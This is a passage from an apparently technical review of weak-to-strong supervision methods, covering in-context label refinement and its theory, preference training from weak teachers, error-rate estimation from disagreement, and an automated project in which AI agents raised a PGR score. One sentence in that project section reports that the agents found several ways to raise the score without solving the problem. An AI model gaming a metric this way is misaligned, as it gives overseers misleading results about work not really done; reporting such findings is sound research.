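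The comparison with the auxiliary loss isn't quite fair. Somerstep and colleagues could not change the loss function of a model they accessed through OpenAI's interface, so they trained on two answers to each question, one from the teacher and one from the strong model. Half of those answers contain no pirate talk, which would lower the style score even if the original loss works well.

Refinement also transferred less of the style than the table suggests. On AlpacaEval, all its content scores were above 8, but its style scores ranged from 4.1 to 6.7. Bootstrapping scored between 7.3 and 8.7 for style with every teacher except Falcon.

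For mathematics, the weak teachers were first trained on gold solutions so that they had some skill to pass on. Refinement raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH, whereas weak training had often lowered it. With GPT-4o-mini, refinement did better than weak training but only slightly better than the unaltered model. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that stronger models may need more sophisticated refinement. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini already solves math problems step by step, so a few examples bring out little more.

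### Inferring an instruction and correcting one label at a time

An appendix to the same paper describes two variants. In one, "infer-and-respond", the strong model reads some weak answers and describes their common style in one sentence. That sentence goes into the prompt as an instruction when the model writes the new labels. Style scores improved, and a person can check one sentence far more easily than thousands of labels.

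The sentence may still fail to capture what the weak teachers were told to do. In one task, they were told to explain science through analogies. The strong model described the result as friendly and engaging, with relatable examples and metaphors. This is close, but a cheerful explanation with an everyday example and no analogy would also fit that description.

"Ask-to-improve" corrects one label at a time. The prompt contains only a question, its weak answer and a request to improve the answer. Somerstep and colleagues designed the method for weak labels that share a fault the strong model might mistake for part of the task. They wanted a model to write about women more often when describing people in 52 male-dominated occupations. The training biographies were all of women but contained deliberate errors, such as calling the astronomer Vera Rubin a botanist. When the strong model inferred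 what several of these biographies had in common, it picked up a disparaging view of women's achievements.

The table shows the results when the model corrected each biography separately. GPT-4o rated accuracy out of 10, and the other columns give the share of new stories that were about women.

| Training labels | GPT-3.5-Turbo accuracy | Stories about women | GPT-4o-mini accuracy | Stories about women |
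|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered model) | 8.97 | 71% | 8.76 | 92% |
| Uncorrected biographies | 7.80 | 100% | 6.81 | 100% |
| Corrected biographies | 9.03 | 96% | 8.77 | 98% |

Correcting the labels preserved most of the change in representation and removed the loss of accuracy. However, a language model had inserted the errors in those labels on request, and such errors may be easier to spot than the ones a weak teacher makes on its own.

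The strong model also sees the wrong answer it is correcting, and can carry some of the errors into its own version. One false biography described the aerospace engineer Judith Love Cohen as a marine biologist who worked on an evacuation system for a ship called Arctic Explorer 13. The corrected version restored her profession but kept the invented ship. In-context refinement avoids this failure because the prompt leaves out the weak answer to the question being labeled.

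### Why flawed examples can be enough

The theory behind the method treats a language model as a blend of many ways of answering, called latent concepts because nobody observes them directly. A persona is one such concept. The model judges from its prompt which concept applies, and answers accordingly:

p(y | x, examples) = Σ p(y | x, k) · p(k | examples)

The sum runs over all concepts k. Here p(y | x, k) is the probability that the strong model gives answer y to question x under concept k, and p(k | examples) is the probability of that concept given the examples. The weak labels affect only p(k | examples), so a false statement in an example does no harm as long as the example still looks more like pirate talk than anything else.

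In this framework, fine-tuning the strong model on weak labels produces a weighted average of the teacher's behaviour and the strong model's original behaviour. The target is the teacher's concept applied with the strong model's accuracy. No weighting produces it, because the teacher's answers are inaccurate and the strong model's original behaviour reflects the wrong blend of concepts.

To prove that refinement does better, Somerstep and colleagues reduce each concept to a linear function, y = βₖ · x plus random noise, where βₖ is a list of d numbers. The target is a single concept, k\*. With m examples in the prompt and n refined labels, the student's expected error is at most a constant multiple of

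dσ²/n + Σ (αₖ / αₖ\*) · e^(−mρ)

The term dσ²/n is ordinary sampling error, where σ² is the noise variance, and it shrinks as the number of refined labels grows. The sum over the wrong concepts measures the error from choosing one of them, and each added example reduces this error by a constant factor. αₖ is the weight that the strong model gives to concept k before it sees any examples, so an unusual target starts with a low weight.

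The rate ρ depends on the teacher. For a teacher with a consistent bias, whose own function is β_w instead of βₖ\*, it is

ρ = (βₖ\* · β_w)² / (36σ²)

The method needs about 3.2 times as many examples when the teacher's overlap with the target, βₖ\* · β_w, is 0.5 as when it is 0.9, because 0.81 / 0.25 = 3.24. For a teacher that is right on average but adds random noise with variance σ′², the rate is 1 / (16(σ² + σ′²)). In both cases, the method still works with a worse teacher, but more slowly.

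This strong claim relies on strong assumptions. The strong model has to treat the examples as independent draws, which the researchers admit is demanding. It must also already have the target concept, because refinement can reweight the concepts it has but cannot add a new one.

### An error that more data does not remove

In August 2025, a group that included several of the same researchers published a less favourable result. In the limitations paper, Somerstep and colleagues showed that the distribution of refined labels has the form

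q_re(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, k) · q̂(k | x)

where q̂(k | x) is the weight that the strong model gives to concept k after it has read the weak examples. The labels we would like have the same form, but with the true weights q(k | x). If the two sets of weights differ, the refined labels are drawn from the wrong distribution, and a larger number of them does not help.

Suppose that the target is always the pirate persona, and that after reading the examples the strong model gives "pirate" a weight of 90% and "ordinary assistant" a weight of 10%. Then

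refined labels = 0.9 · (pirate answers) + 0.1 · (ordinary answers)

About 10% of the refined labels are in plain English, whether there are 100 labels or 10,000, and a student trained on them learns to reproduce this mixture. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the share of its answers in pirate speak from 3 percentage points to 0.3, but that share still settles at 90% rather than 100%.

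When the target is itself a mixture, the outcome depends on how the mistakes balance. The weights follow from how often the model takes one concept for another:

q̂(k | x) = Σ q(k′ | x) · P(model infers k when the truth is k′)

If 70% of the answers should be in pirate style and 30% in plain style, and the model mistakes each style for the other 10% of the time, the pirate share is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 instead of 0.7. If the target is half and half, the mistakes cancel and the share is correct. Confusion leaves an error whenever it changes the overall proportions, which it always does if the target is a single concept.

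The analysis also covers correcting one label at a time. In this case, the weight on a wrong concept falls exponentially with the squared distance between the answers the strong model would predict from a weak teacher under that concept and under the right one. The corrected labels are therefore good on questions where the two predictions differ clearly, but not where they are similar. Even where they differ clearly, the correction can fail if the teacher's actual answers are far from the prediction under the right concept.

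*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) found such confusion in a real model. It tested a Qwen model on base-9 arithmetic, using the same model as teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contained the correct final answer but no working. Fewer than 4% of the calculations by either teacher or student were in base 9 in all five training settings, so the correct label was not enough to reveal the convention that produced it.

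### What changed between the two theorems

One paper proves that the error from wrong concepts vanishes and the other that it remains, but they make different assumptions.

| | Transfer-learning paper | Limitations paper |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A single concept | Any mixture of concepts |
| Form of the concepts | Linear functions at right angles to one another | Any known parametric family |
| Teacher's bias | Has no overlap with any wrong concept | May make one concept look like another |
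| What grows | Examples in the prompt and refined labels | Refined labels, with the prompt length fixed |

The last row explains much of the disagreement. Suppose the strong model initially assigns equal probability to the two personas, and five examples move the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of the pirate. Five more examples of the same strength would move the odds to 81 to 1, reducing the weight on the wrong persona from 10% to 1.2%. So the error in the pirate example is permanent only if the prompt stays the same length.

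Longer prompts help only if the weak examples favour the right concept. The transfer-learning paper ensures this by assuming that a biased teacher's answers never favour a wrong concept. The limitations paper reasonably drops this assumption, because a strong model cannot know in advance how its teacher's answers are biased. If the weak answers resemble a wrong concept more than the right one, each additional example makes the strong model more likely to choose the wrong concept.

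### Identifying the concept directly

The limitations paper also proposes a procedure that does converge on the target. It requires answers from the weak model before and after alignment, and from the strong model before alignment. Alignment here means the training that taught the weak model the task.

1. Fit a statistical model to the unaligned answers to estimate the concepts that each model uses.
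2. Fit another to the aligned weak model's answers, which gives its concepts and how often it uses each.
3. Match each of these concepts to the nearest one in the unaligned weak model.
4. Combine the strong model's way of answering under each concept with the aligned weak model's proportions.

In effect, the strong model supplies the content of every answer, and the teacher supplies only the proportions. The strong model never has to infer a concept from a prompt, so this source of error disappears. The matching works only if alignment moved each of the weak model's concepts by less than its distance from the others.

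Somerstep and colleagues describe the procedure as impractical. It requires a formula for how a language model produces text under each concept, with parameters that the data determine uniquely. For a hidden Markov model, which treats text as the output of a chain of unseen states, every state must have a token that no other state can produce. Nobody can write down such a formula for mathematical reasoning. The procedure is meant to show that the information needed to do better than refinement exists in principle.

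The researchers were able to run a simplified version on the pirate task. They sampled answers from a base model, which they assumed to be a mixture of a wanted and an unwanted persona, and sorted the answers into clusters. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the cluster most similar to the weak labels. The student learned the persona and kept its accuracy. In-context refinement also kept the accuracy but transferred only part of the persona. This version filters the strong model's own answers, using the weak labels to choose which to keep, and the clustering is easy here because the two personas are distinct.

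On GSM8K, the same researchers compared refinement with an "oracle", GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on answers from GPT-4o. The oracle did better, so refined labels leave room for improvement. But this does not show that confusion about concepts is the cause, because GPT-4o also knows more mathematics than GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### Weak-to-Strong Reasoning

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) described a similar, independently developed method in July 2024, two months after the first version of the transfer-learning paper. The method is an early form of in-context refinement combined with a filter, and its results show how much each part contributes. Three smaller teachers had each learned from gold solutions to half of the training problems. The strong model, Llama2-70B, had only the questions from the other half, 7,000 for GSM8K and 6,000 for MATH.

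In stage 1, the weak teacher solves every problem. The strong model then solves the same problems with four of the teacher's solutions, chosen at random, in its prompt. A problem stays in the training set only if the two models' final answers agree. The strong model then trains on the teacher's solutions, its own, or both. On GSM8K, between 88% and 92% of the answers that passed this check were correct.

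The table shows the strong model's accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, after one round of training. The rows that keep only correct answers use the gold labels and are there for comparison.

| Training data | Llama2-7B as teacher | Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Teacher's own accuracy) | 33.8 | 25.2 | 59.5 |
| All weak solutions | 42.4 | 29.0 | 61.3 |
| Weak solutions, correct answers only | 54.2 | 46.4 | 67.6 |
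| All rewritten solutions | 59.1 | 58.6 | 62.3 |
| Rewritten solutions, both models agree | 61.7 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Rewritten solutions, correct answers only | 64.3 | 63.9 | 66.6 |

With the two weaker teachers, students trained on unfiltered rewritten solutions did better than students trained on the teacher's own solutions after a perfect filter had removed every wrong answer. With Gemma-2B the difference was 12 points. Rewriting therefore gave the student something that selecting among the teacher's answers could not. With Mistral-7B, a much better teacher, the filtered solutions did better.

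Most of this improvement comes from the prompt, not fine-tuning. Without examples, Llama2-70B solved 18.4% of the GSM8K test problems. With four of Gemma-2B's solutions in its prompt and no training, it solved 56.5%. Two rounds of Stage 1 raised this to 60.1%. When Yang and colleagues picked the four examples carefully, the prompt alone gave 64.1% and fine-tuning added only 0.7 points. The choice of examples mattered more than the training, but the researchers leave open how to choose them without gold labels.

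Stage 2 uses the teacher's mistakes as examples of what to avoid. The improved strong model solves each problem ten times, and if at least six attempts agree, their answer counts as correct. If the teacher gave a different answer, its solution becomes the rejected half of a preference pair, and one of the strong model's solutions becomes the preferred half. If the teacher gave the same answer, its solution is preferred, and one of the strong model's attempts that reached a different answer is rejected.

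In one problem, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The teacher overlooked the word "twice" and answered 15. The strong model correctly answered 25, so the resulting pair teaches it to avoid the teacher's mistake.

The researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO (direct preference optimisation) and ORPO. DPO makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. ORPO is a variant that also keeps training the model to imitate the preferred answers.

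| Teacher | GSM8K after Stage 1 | DPO | ORPO | MATH after Stage 1 | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 62.6 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| Gemma-2B | 56.0 | 64.5 | 63.9 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 14.8 | 13.4 | 17.0 |

Stage 2 starts from the model trained on both kinds of solution because its answers were more varied, though it was not always the most accurate model from Stage 1. The best GSM8K result matches the accuracy from training on gold solutions, which is about 72% when calculated from the reported PGR values. With Llama2-7B as the teacher, DPO lowered accuracy by 0.2 points when both solutions in each pair came from the strong model, so the weak model's solutions helped even when they were wrong.

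The MATH results are less impressive. The models agreed on few answers, so the researchers added problems on which the models had disagreed to the training sets for two of the teachers. Only 25–46% of the training answers were correct. DPO then made the student worse with all three teachers. ORPO helped by one to two points, or 5 to 11 problems out of 500. On the two hardest difficulty levels, however, the resulting models surpassed the one trained on gold solutions.

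A third test used OlympicArena, a set of olympiad problems, with Llama3-8B-Instruct as the teacher and Llama3-70B as the student. Rewriting assumes that the strong model, prompted with weak examples, outperforms its teacher, but here it scored 8.6% against the teacher's 11.8%. Fine-tuning on its rewritten solutions gave 9.6%, compared with 12.5% for plain weak training. Both stages together reached 15.7%, but on 313 test problems that is only ten more correct answers than weak training. It is therefore worth comparing the prompted strong model with its teacher before rewriting any labels.

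### What has followed

Some later methods also compare the two models' answers. *SwS* (2025) uses a weaker teacher to label new problems of the kinds a student gets wrong, and removes those on which teacher and student consistently disagree. The student then improved further through reinforcement learning, although it was already generally better than its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* extends learning from the teacher's mistakes to tasks that require a series of actions. It trains the strong model on the weak model's failed attempts as well as its successful ones.

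*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trains the student to imitate long chains of reasoning from a small teacher that has already learned to reason, instead of refining the teacher's labels. One variant uses only chains that end in a wrong answer, which is an extreme test of whether a teacher can pass on a way of working without correct results.

A larger group of methods changes the form of the label. In on-policy self-distillation, the student answers a question without extra material in its prompt. A copy of the model with that material then scores each token of the answer, and the student learns to match the copy's probabilities. In-context refinement also uses a model with a better prompt to teach the same model without that prompt, but its training target is a rewritten answer instead of a set of probabilities for every token.

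The additional material makes a large difference. In one experiment, *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) had a model learn the contents of articles. Accuracy was 89% when the teaching copy saw the article and a worked answer, and 75% when it saw only the article. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) uses the method closest in form to in-context refinement, showing the copy a solved example from a different problem. Most of these methods rely on reference solutions, so they don't show that weak labels would work as well. *GATES* (2026) doesn't use verified answers. Its teaching copy reads a source document that the student cannot see, and the method uses agreement among the copy's answers to choose what to train on.

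Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, use two weak models and transfer only the difference between them. For each possible next token, they take the strong model's score z before it is converted into a probability, and adjust it:

target = softmax(z_strong + λ · (z_better − z_worse))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and λ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the strong model scores two tokens at 2 and 1, which gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. The better weak model scores them at 1 and 1.5, and the worse one at 1 and 0.5. Subtracting the worse model's scores from the better one's gives 0 and 1, so with λ = 1 the adjusted scores are 2 and 2, and each token has a probability of 50%. The subtraction cancels anything the two weak models have in common, including mistakes.

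This method resembles the concept-identification procedure, which also compares a weak model before and after training, but it doesn't require anyone to describe the concepts. The student was Qwen3-8B, which averaged 17.0% on four sets of competition mathematics problems. In one test, the teacher was a four-billion-parameter version that had improved from 14.9% to 48.8% through reinforcement learning. Distilling the teacher directly raised the student to 46.5%. Using the difference between the teacher before and after its training raised the student to 51.8%, three points above the teacher. However, the teacher was weaker than the student only in size, and it had learned from problems with verifiable answers.

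A stricter test used two ordinary models that were both worse than the student, averaging 14.9% and 1.7%. The student still improved from 17.0% to 23.0% in mathematics and from 57.6% to 58.8% on three programming benchmarks. The gains are smaller, but none of the supervision came from a better model or from gold labels for the task.

*Weaken to Strengthen* (2026) compares a model with a deliberately weakened copy of itself, so it needs no separate teacher. It trains the model to favour tokens to which the original gives much more probability than the copy does. *Allspark* (2026) does not train the strong model. Instead, a small teacher learns to write useful passages of reasoning by taking turns with another small model. At inference, a strong model replaces the other small model and writes the final answer.

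## Estimating the teacher's error rates and computing corrected labels

In-context refinement discards the weak teacher's answer to each question it relabels. For a yes-or-no question, or a choice between two responses, that answer is useful evidence even if the teacher is often wrong. It is a noisy reading of the true label, like the result of an imperfect medical test. The probability that a patient who tests positive is ill depends on how common the illness is, and on how often the test is positive for people who have it and for people who don't.

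Three numbers play the same roles for a label. The prior π is the probability that the true label is "yes" before anyone looks at the weak label, and the strong model can supply it. The true-positive rate t is how often the teacher answers "yes" when the truth is "yes". The false-positive rate f is how often it answers "yes" when the truth is "no". Bayes' rule combines them into a corrected probability, called the posterior:

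P(yes | teacher answers "yes") = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The purity formula for filters has the same form because a filter's decision to keep a label is itself a noisy reading of whether the label is correct.

Suppose the strong model gives "yes" a prior of 0.2 and the teacher answers "yes". If the teacher says "yes" with probability 0.7 when the true answer is yes and 0.3 when it is no, the posterior for "yes" is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 0.37. "No" is still more likely, so the correction overturns the weak label. If those rates are 0.9 and 0.1, the posterior is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69, and the correction keeps the weak label.

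| Teacher's rates (t, f) | Posterior for "yes" if teacher answers "yes" | If teacher answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

When the teacher answers "yes", Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by t/f, the ratio of its true-positive rate to its false-positive rate. A prior of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, so a "yes" raises the probability above one half only if t/f is above 4. If t and f are equal, the teacher answers "yes" equally often whatever the truth is, so its answer leaves the prior unchanged.

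The student can train on the posterior itself instead of a rounded label. For a posterior of 0.37, the loss is −0.37 log p − 0.63 log(1 − p), where p is the student's probability for "yes". This loss is smallest at p = 0.37. Training on the posterior keeps uncertain examples that a filter would drop. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues also blends the teacher's label with the student's own prediction, but it uses the same weight schedule for every example, whereas Bayes' rule gives the teacher's label more weight where the teacher is more reliable.

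The rule assumes that, given the correct label, the teacher's errors are independent of the strong model's. If the two models share a bias, the rule counts it twice. Suppose both prefer long responses. The strong model gives the longer response a prior of 0.8, and the teacher picks it too. If the teacher picks a response with probability 0.7 when it is better and 0.3 when it is worse, the posterior rises to 0.90. But if the teacher was reacting only to length, its choice added no information and the posterior should have stayed at 0.8.

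### Inferring error rates from disagreement

Gold labels make it possible to measure t and f by counting. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate them without gold labels when several clinicians record different answers about the same patient. Their procedure uses the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each clinician's error rates as if that guess were right. It then uses those rates in Bayes' rule to calculate a better guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

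A simple case shows why disagreement carries this information. Suppose three sources label the same yes-or-no questions, make their mistakes independently, and are as accurate on "yes" questions as on "no" questions. Write s = 2 · accuracy − 1 for each source, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. For any two sources, the rate at which they agree satisfies

2 · agreement − 1 = s₁ · s₂

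If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the source in the first two pairs, s² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so s is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The other two sources have accuracies of 80% and 70%. The calculation uses no gold labels, but it does assume that the sources do better than chance.

Shared mistakes distort the accuracy estimates. If the two best sources made some of the same errors and agreed on 84% of the questions instead of 74%, the first would appear to be 98% accurate. The third source's estimated accuracy would drop from 70% to 67%, even though its mistakes are independent of the others'. Language models often make the same mistakes, so this seriously limits the method.

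Programmatic weak supervision applied the same idea to machine learning. In Snorkel, a system Stanford researchers described in 2017, users write short programs that label data by simple rules, such as marking a message as spam if it contains a certain phrase. The rules overlap and conflict. Snorkel estimates each rule's accuracy from the pattern of conflicts, computes a probability for each label, and trains a model on the probabilities.

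A single weak teacher gives only one label per question, so there is no agreement rate to measure. Even with two sources, the agreement rate gives only the product s₁ · s₂, not the individual factors. Two possible substitutes for the missing sources are the share of positives within each group of examples the teacher labels the same way, and the strong model's own predictions.

### Learning from two unlabelled sets

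*Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) presents a method based on the share of true positives in each of two sets of texts. A language model first sorts the texts into those it labels positive and those it labels negative. The method then ignores the individual labels and treats the two groups as unlabelled sets, D and D′, with shares θ and θ′, where θ is larger than θ′. As the paper acknowledges, Lu and colleagues had shown in 2019 that a classifier can learn from two such sets alone, provided the shares differ.

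With gold labels, a classifier minimises its average loss over true positives and true negatives, each weighted by how common it is:

R = π · E₊[ℓ₊] + (1 − π) · E₋[ℓ₋]

ℓ₊ is the loss for treating an example as positive and ℓ₋ the loss for treating it as negative. E₊ and E₋ are averages over true positives and true negatives, and π is the overall share of positives. Nobody can calculate those averages without knowing which examples are which, but the same quantity can be written with averages over the two piles:

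R = E_D[a · ℓ₊ − b · ℓ₋] + E_D′[d · ℓ₋ − c · ℓ₊]

The four weights depend only on the shares:

- a = (1 − θ′)π / (θ − θ′)
- b = θ′(1 − π) / (θ − θ′)
- c = (1 − θ)π / (θ − θ′)
- d = θ(1 − π) / (θ − θ′)

Suppose half of all texts are positive, with 80% positives in D and 30% in D′. The weights are then a = 0.7, b = 0.3, c = 0.2 and d = 0.8. True negatives make up 20% of D, so they add 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 to the weight on ℓ₊, which they should not affect. They also make up 70% of D′, where they subtract 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so their contributions cancel. True positives contribute 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.5, which equals π. For ℓ₋, the true positives cancel in the same way. On average, the classifier therefore minimises the loss it would have had with gold labels.

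The positive pile does not need to be mostly positive. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.2 and rates of 0.7 and 0.3, 37% of the examples the teacher marks "yes" are positive, compared with 10% of those it marks "no". That difference is enough in principle. But every weight has θ − θ′ in the denominator, so the method becomes unstable when the piles have similar shares of positives. If half of all texts are positive and the shares are 0.6 and 0.5, the weights are between 2 and 3. The loss is then a small difference between large numbers, and chance variation in the data can be larger than that difference.

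Another problem is that the minus signs let a flexible model push the estimated loss far below zero, although an ordinary loss cannot be negative, by memorising the training examples in the subtracted terms. In 2020, Lu and colleagues proposed a correction, which is the "robust" part of the method's name. It groups the terms by class, a · E_D[ℓ₊] − c · E_D′[ℓ₊] for positives and d · E_D′[ℓ₋] − b · E_D[ℓ₋] for negatives. Each group estimates a quantity that is never negative. If a group's estimate drops below zero during training, the correction multiplies it by a negative number, so any further drop raises the loss.

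After training, the classifier sorts the whole collection again. The new piles should be purer than the old ones, and the next round starts from them.

The Japanese conference paper *LLM推定ラベルと弱教師あり学習による反復的アノテーション更新* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025) compares the same method with ordinary training on the same labels. Five small models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3-8B, supplied the first labels for three tasks: recognising fake news, recognising satire in Romanian news, and judging whether a chatbot's answer is safe. Over five rounds of training and relabelling, ordinary training got steadily worse as the classifier learned the initial errors. Learning from the two piles improved in most cases, and the robust version did better than the basic one throughout.

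The harder tests covered protein structure classification, patents on green plastics, and sentiment in social media posts about the coronavirus. Asano and colleagues compared their method with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which tried to improve their own labels through self-criticism. They report that their method consistently outperformed both. They say self-criticism fails in these fields because the models don't know enough to recognise their mistakes. In the NeurIPS version, they also used the refined classifier to train language models for safety.

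The method doesn't need a gold label for any particular training example, but it does need θ and θ′. In the main comparison of the Japanese paper, Asano and colleagues calculated them from gold labels for the entire training set, which the method is meant to do without. They then estimated θ and θ′ from 50 or 100 randomly chosen gold labels, and accuracy stayed close to what it was with the full set. This is better than one might expect, because if 25 of the 50 labels fall into each pile, an estimate of θ = 0.8 has a standard error of 0.08.

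The experiments in the Japanese paper are limited evidence about weak teachers and strong students, because the student, Llama-3.2-1B with an extra output layer, was usually smaller than the model that labelled its data. Its gains came from having many examples and a suitable loss, not from greater ability. The evidence is also limited by the formula's assumption that positives in D resemble positives in D′. A language model that mislabels every sarcastic complaint violates this assumption, because those complaints then appear in only one of the two sets and their contributions no longer cancel.

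### The Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher

The other possible source of a second reading is the strong model's own predictions. The most developed method of this kind comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the April 2026 project in which Wen and colleagues had AI agents raise PGR on chat data from a human baseline of 0.23 to 0.97. The project used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The researchers chose this pair because the gap between the two models was wide, the teacher did better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours.

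Every task was a choice between two labels. On chat data, the model chose the better of two responses. On mathematics and coding, it classified a solution as correct or incorrect. The tests included material unlike the training data, such as AIME competition problems for mathematics and programming problems harder than those used in training.

The human baseline was the best of four earlier methods that two of the researchers tuned on the chat data:

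- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the labels the teacher was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, in which the student learns from labels it generates itself
- critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same data. Each had an isolated workspace, and they shared findings through a forum and a common store of code. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR, calculated from gold labels they could not see. Over five days, they used a total of 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000.

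The agents started from different, vaguely described directions, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. In a comparison run without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, mainly self-training. According to Anthropic, these agents still reached almost three times the human baseline. During development, agents also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing. Without one, they tended to test an idea in a small experiment first and run full training only if it worked.

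The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem, which the researchers had not predicted.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the resulting methods in detail. The one that reached 0.97 is not among them.

| Method | What it does with the weak labels | PGR on chat |
|---|---|---|
| Probe-weighted resampling | Keeps them, but draws doubtful examples less often | 0.93 |
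| EM posterior | Replaces them with corrected probabilities | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half that best fits the student's representations | 0.75 |
| Two-phase curriculum | Trains on confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Replaces them with the student's predictions, softened where learning was slow | 0.62 |

### The EM posterior step by step

The EM-posterior method applies the noisy-reading model to the choice between two responses, A and B.

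1. The untrained strong model chooses between the responses several times, with different prompt templates and with the responses in both orders. Each time, the method records the margin, log p(A) − log p(B). Three templates and two orders give six margins.
2. The margins supply a prior probability π(x) that A is better. They also go into a short description of each pair x, which consists of the teacher's confidence, the average margin, the spread of the margins, and whether the average margin favours the same response as the teacher.
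3. The teacher's true- and false-positive rates may differ from pair to pair. The method calculates each rate from the description, using a weighted sum that a standard function converts to a number between 0 and 1.
4. It chooses the weights that make the teacher's actual labels as probable as possible. No gold labels are necessary, because the true answer appears only as a probability: P(teacher picks A) = π(x)t(x) + (1 − π(x))f(x)
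5. Bayes' rule combines the prior, the rates and the teacher's choice into a posterior for each pair. A further adjustment, called tempering, sharpens confident posteriors and softens uncertain ones.
6. The student trains on the posteriors. Its predictions then help to re-estimate the teacher's rates, which give new posteriors. The method does this twice.

After training, the student answers on its own, and the error rates have no further use.

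The fourth step can recover the rates because the teacher's choices vary with the strong model's opinion. Suppose the rates are the same for all pairs. Where the strong model gives A a probability of 0.9, the teacher picks A 66% of the time, and where it gives A a probability of 0.1, the teacher picks A 34% of the time. This gives two equations:

0.9t + 0.1f = 0.66

0.1t + 0.9f = 0.34

The only solution is t = 0.7 and f = 0.3. The strong model takes the place of the extra clinicians in Dawid and Skene's procedure.

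But this works only if the strong model's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose it is overconfident, and A is really better in 70% of the pairs to which it gives 0.9 and in 30% of those to which it gives 0.1. A teacher that picks A 70% of the time when A is better and 30% of the time when B is better will then pick A in 58% of the first group and 42% of the second. Solving the equations with 0.9 and 0.1 gives t = 0.6 and f = 0.4, which makes the teacher look less accurate than it is. The posterior therefore gives too much weight to the strong model's overconfident probabilities.

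The description of each pair adds to this risk because it includes whether the teacher agrees with the strong model. If the method also has the strong model's choice, the teacher's choice can be inferred. The method could then fit the weak labels almost perfectly by treating the teacher as right whenever it agrees with the strong model and wrong whenever it doesn't, and the posterior would repeat the strong model's choices. The reported PGR of 0.78 doesn't measure how far this happened, since a strong model's own choices may be much more accurate than its weak teacher's.

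The last step has a similar weakness. If a student memorises some of the teacher's mistakes during training, its predictions will match them afterwards and make them look correct. The epiplexity method avoids this by splitting the data in two and training a model on each half to label the other, so no model relabels examples it was trained on. It then measures how much the student's loss on each example falls during a trial run. It moves the labels of the 40% of examples with the smallest drop toward 0.5, on the theory that a label the student cannot learn from is probably noise.

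### Weighting and selecting instead of correcting

Probe-weighted resampling starts by training a simple classifier, or probe, on the strong model's hidden states for pairs of responses in both orders. The probe finds a direction in the hidden states that behaves like a judgement, meaning that the answer reverses when the responses swap places. This technique, called contrast-consistent search, uses no labels, so it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better". The method chooses the end that agrees with most of the weak labels.

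The probe then determines each training example's weight, which sets how often the example appears. If the probe and teacher agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so the weight is a small fraction of the lower confidence. The student trains on the resulting data for one pass.

Next comes a search that uses no labels. The method makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves in the directions that raise this score, averaged over 200 training examples:

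score = (1 − |p − (1 − p_swapped)|) · |2p − 1|

Here p is the model's probability that the response shown first is better, and p_swapped is that probability after the two responses swap places. If p is 0.9 and p_swapped is 0.1, the model favours the same response both times, and the score is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If the model gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, the score falls to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The search therefore favours confident answers that don't depend on order, but it doesn't directly favour correct ones. A model that always chose the longer response would also score well, so the student has to start from a point where answering correctly is the easiest way to be consistent. The method trains 16 students from different random seeds, removes the most extreme predictions, and averages the rest.

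The teacher provides little more than a starting direction and a rough check, yet this procedure has the highest PGR of the five. This fits the suggestion by Burns and colleagues that weak labels mainly bring out what the student already knows.

Overlap density keeps the weak labels and selects among them, as the filters described earlier do, but it takes its signals mostly from the student. It scores each example by four criteria:

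- whether a simple classifier trained on the other examples can predict the weak label from the student's representation
- whether examples with similar representations have the same weak label
- whether there are many similar examples
- whether the teacher is moderately uncertain, with probabilities near 0.11 or 0.89 rated best

The last criterion rejects near-certain labels because they may reflect a shortcut, and very uncertain ones because they are probably noise. The method adds the four scores, keeps the top-scoring half of the examples with equal numbers from each class, and trains the student on them. If mistakes are random, labels that fit the student's representation of the data are more likely to be right. A consistent mistake could easily pass the first two criteria, because similar examples would all have the same wrong label and a classifier could learn to predict it.

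### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

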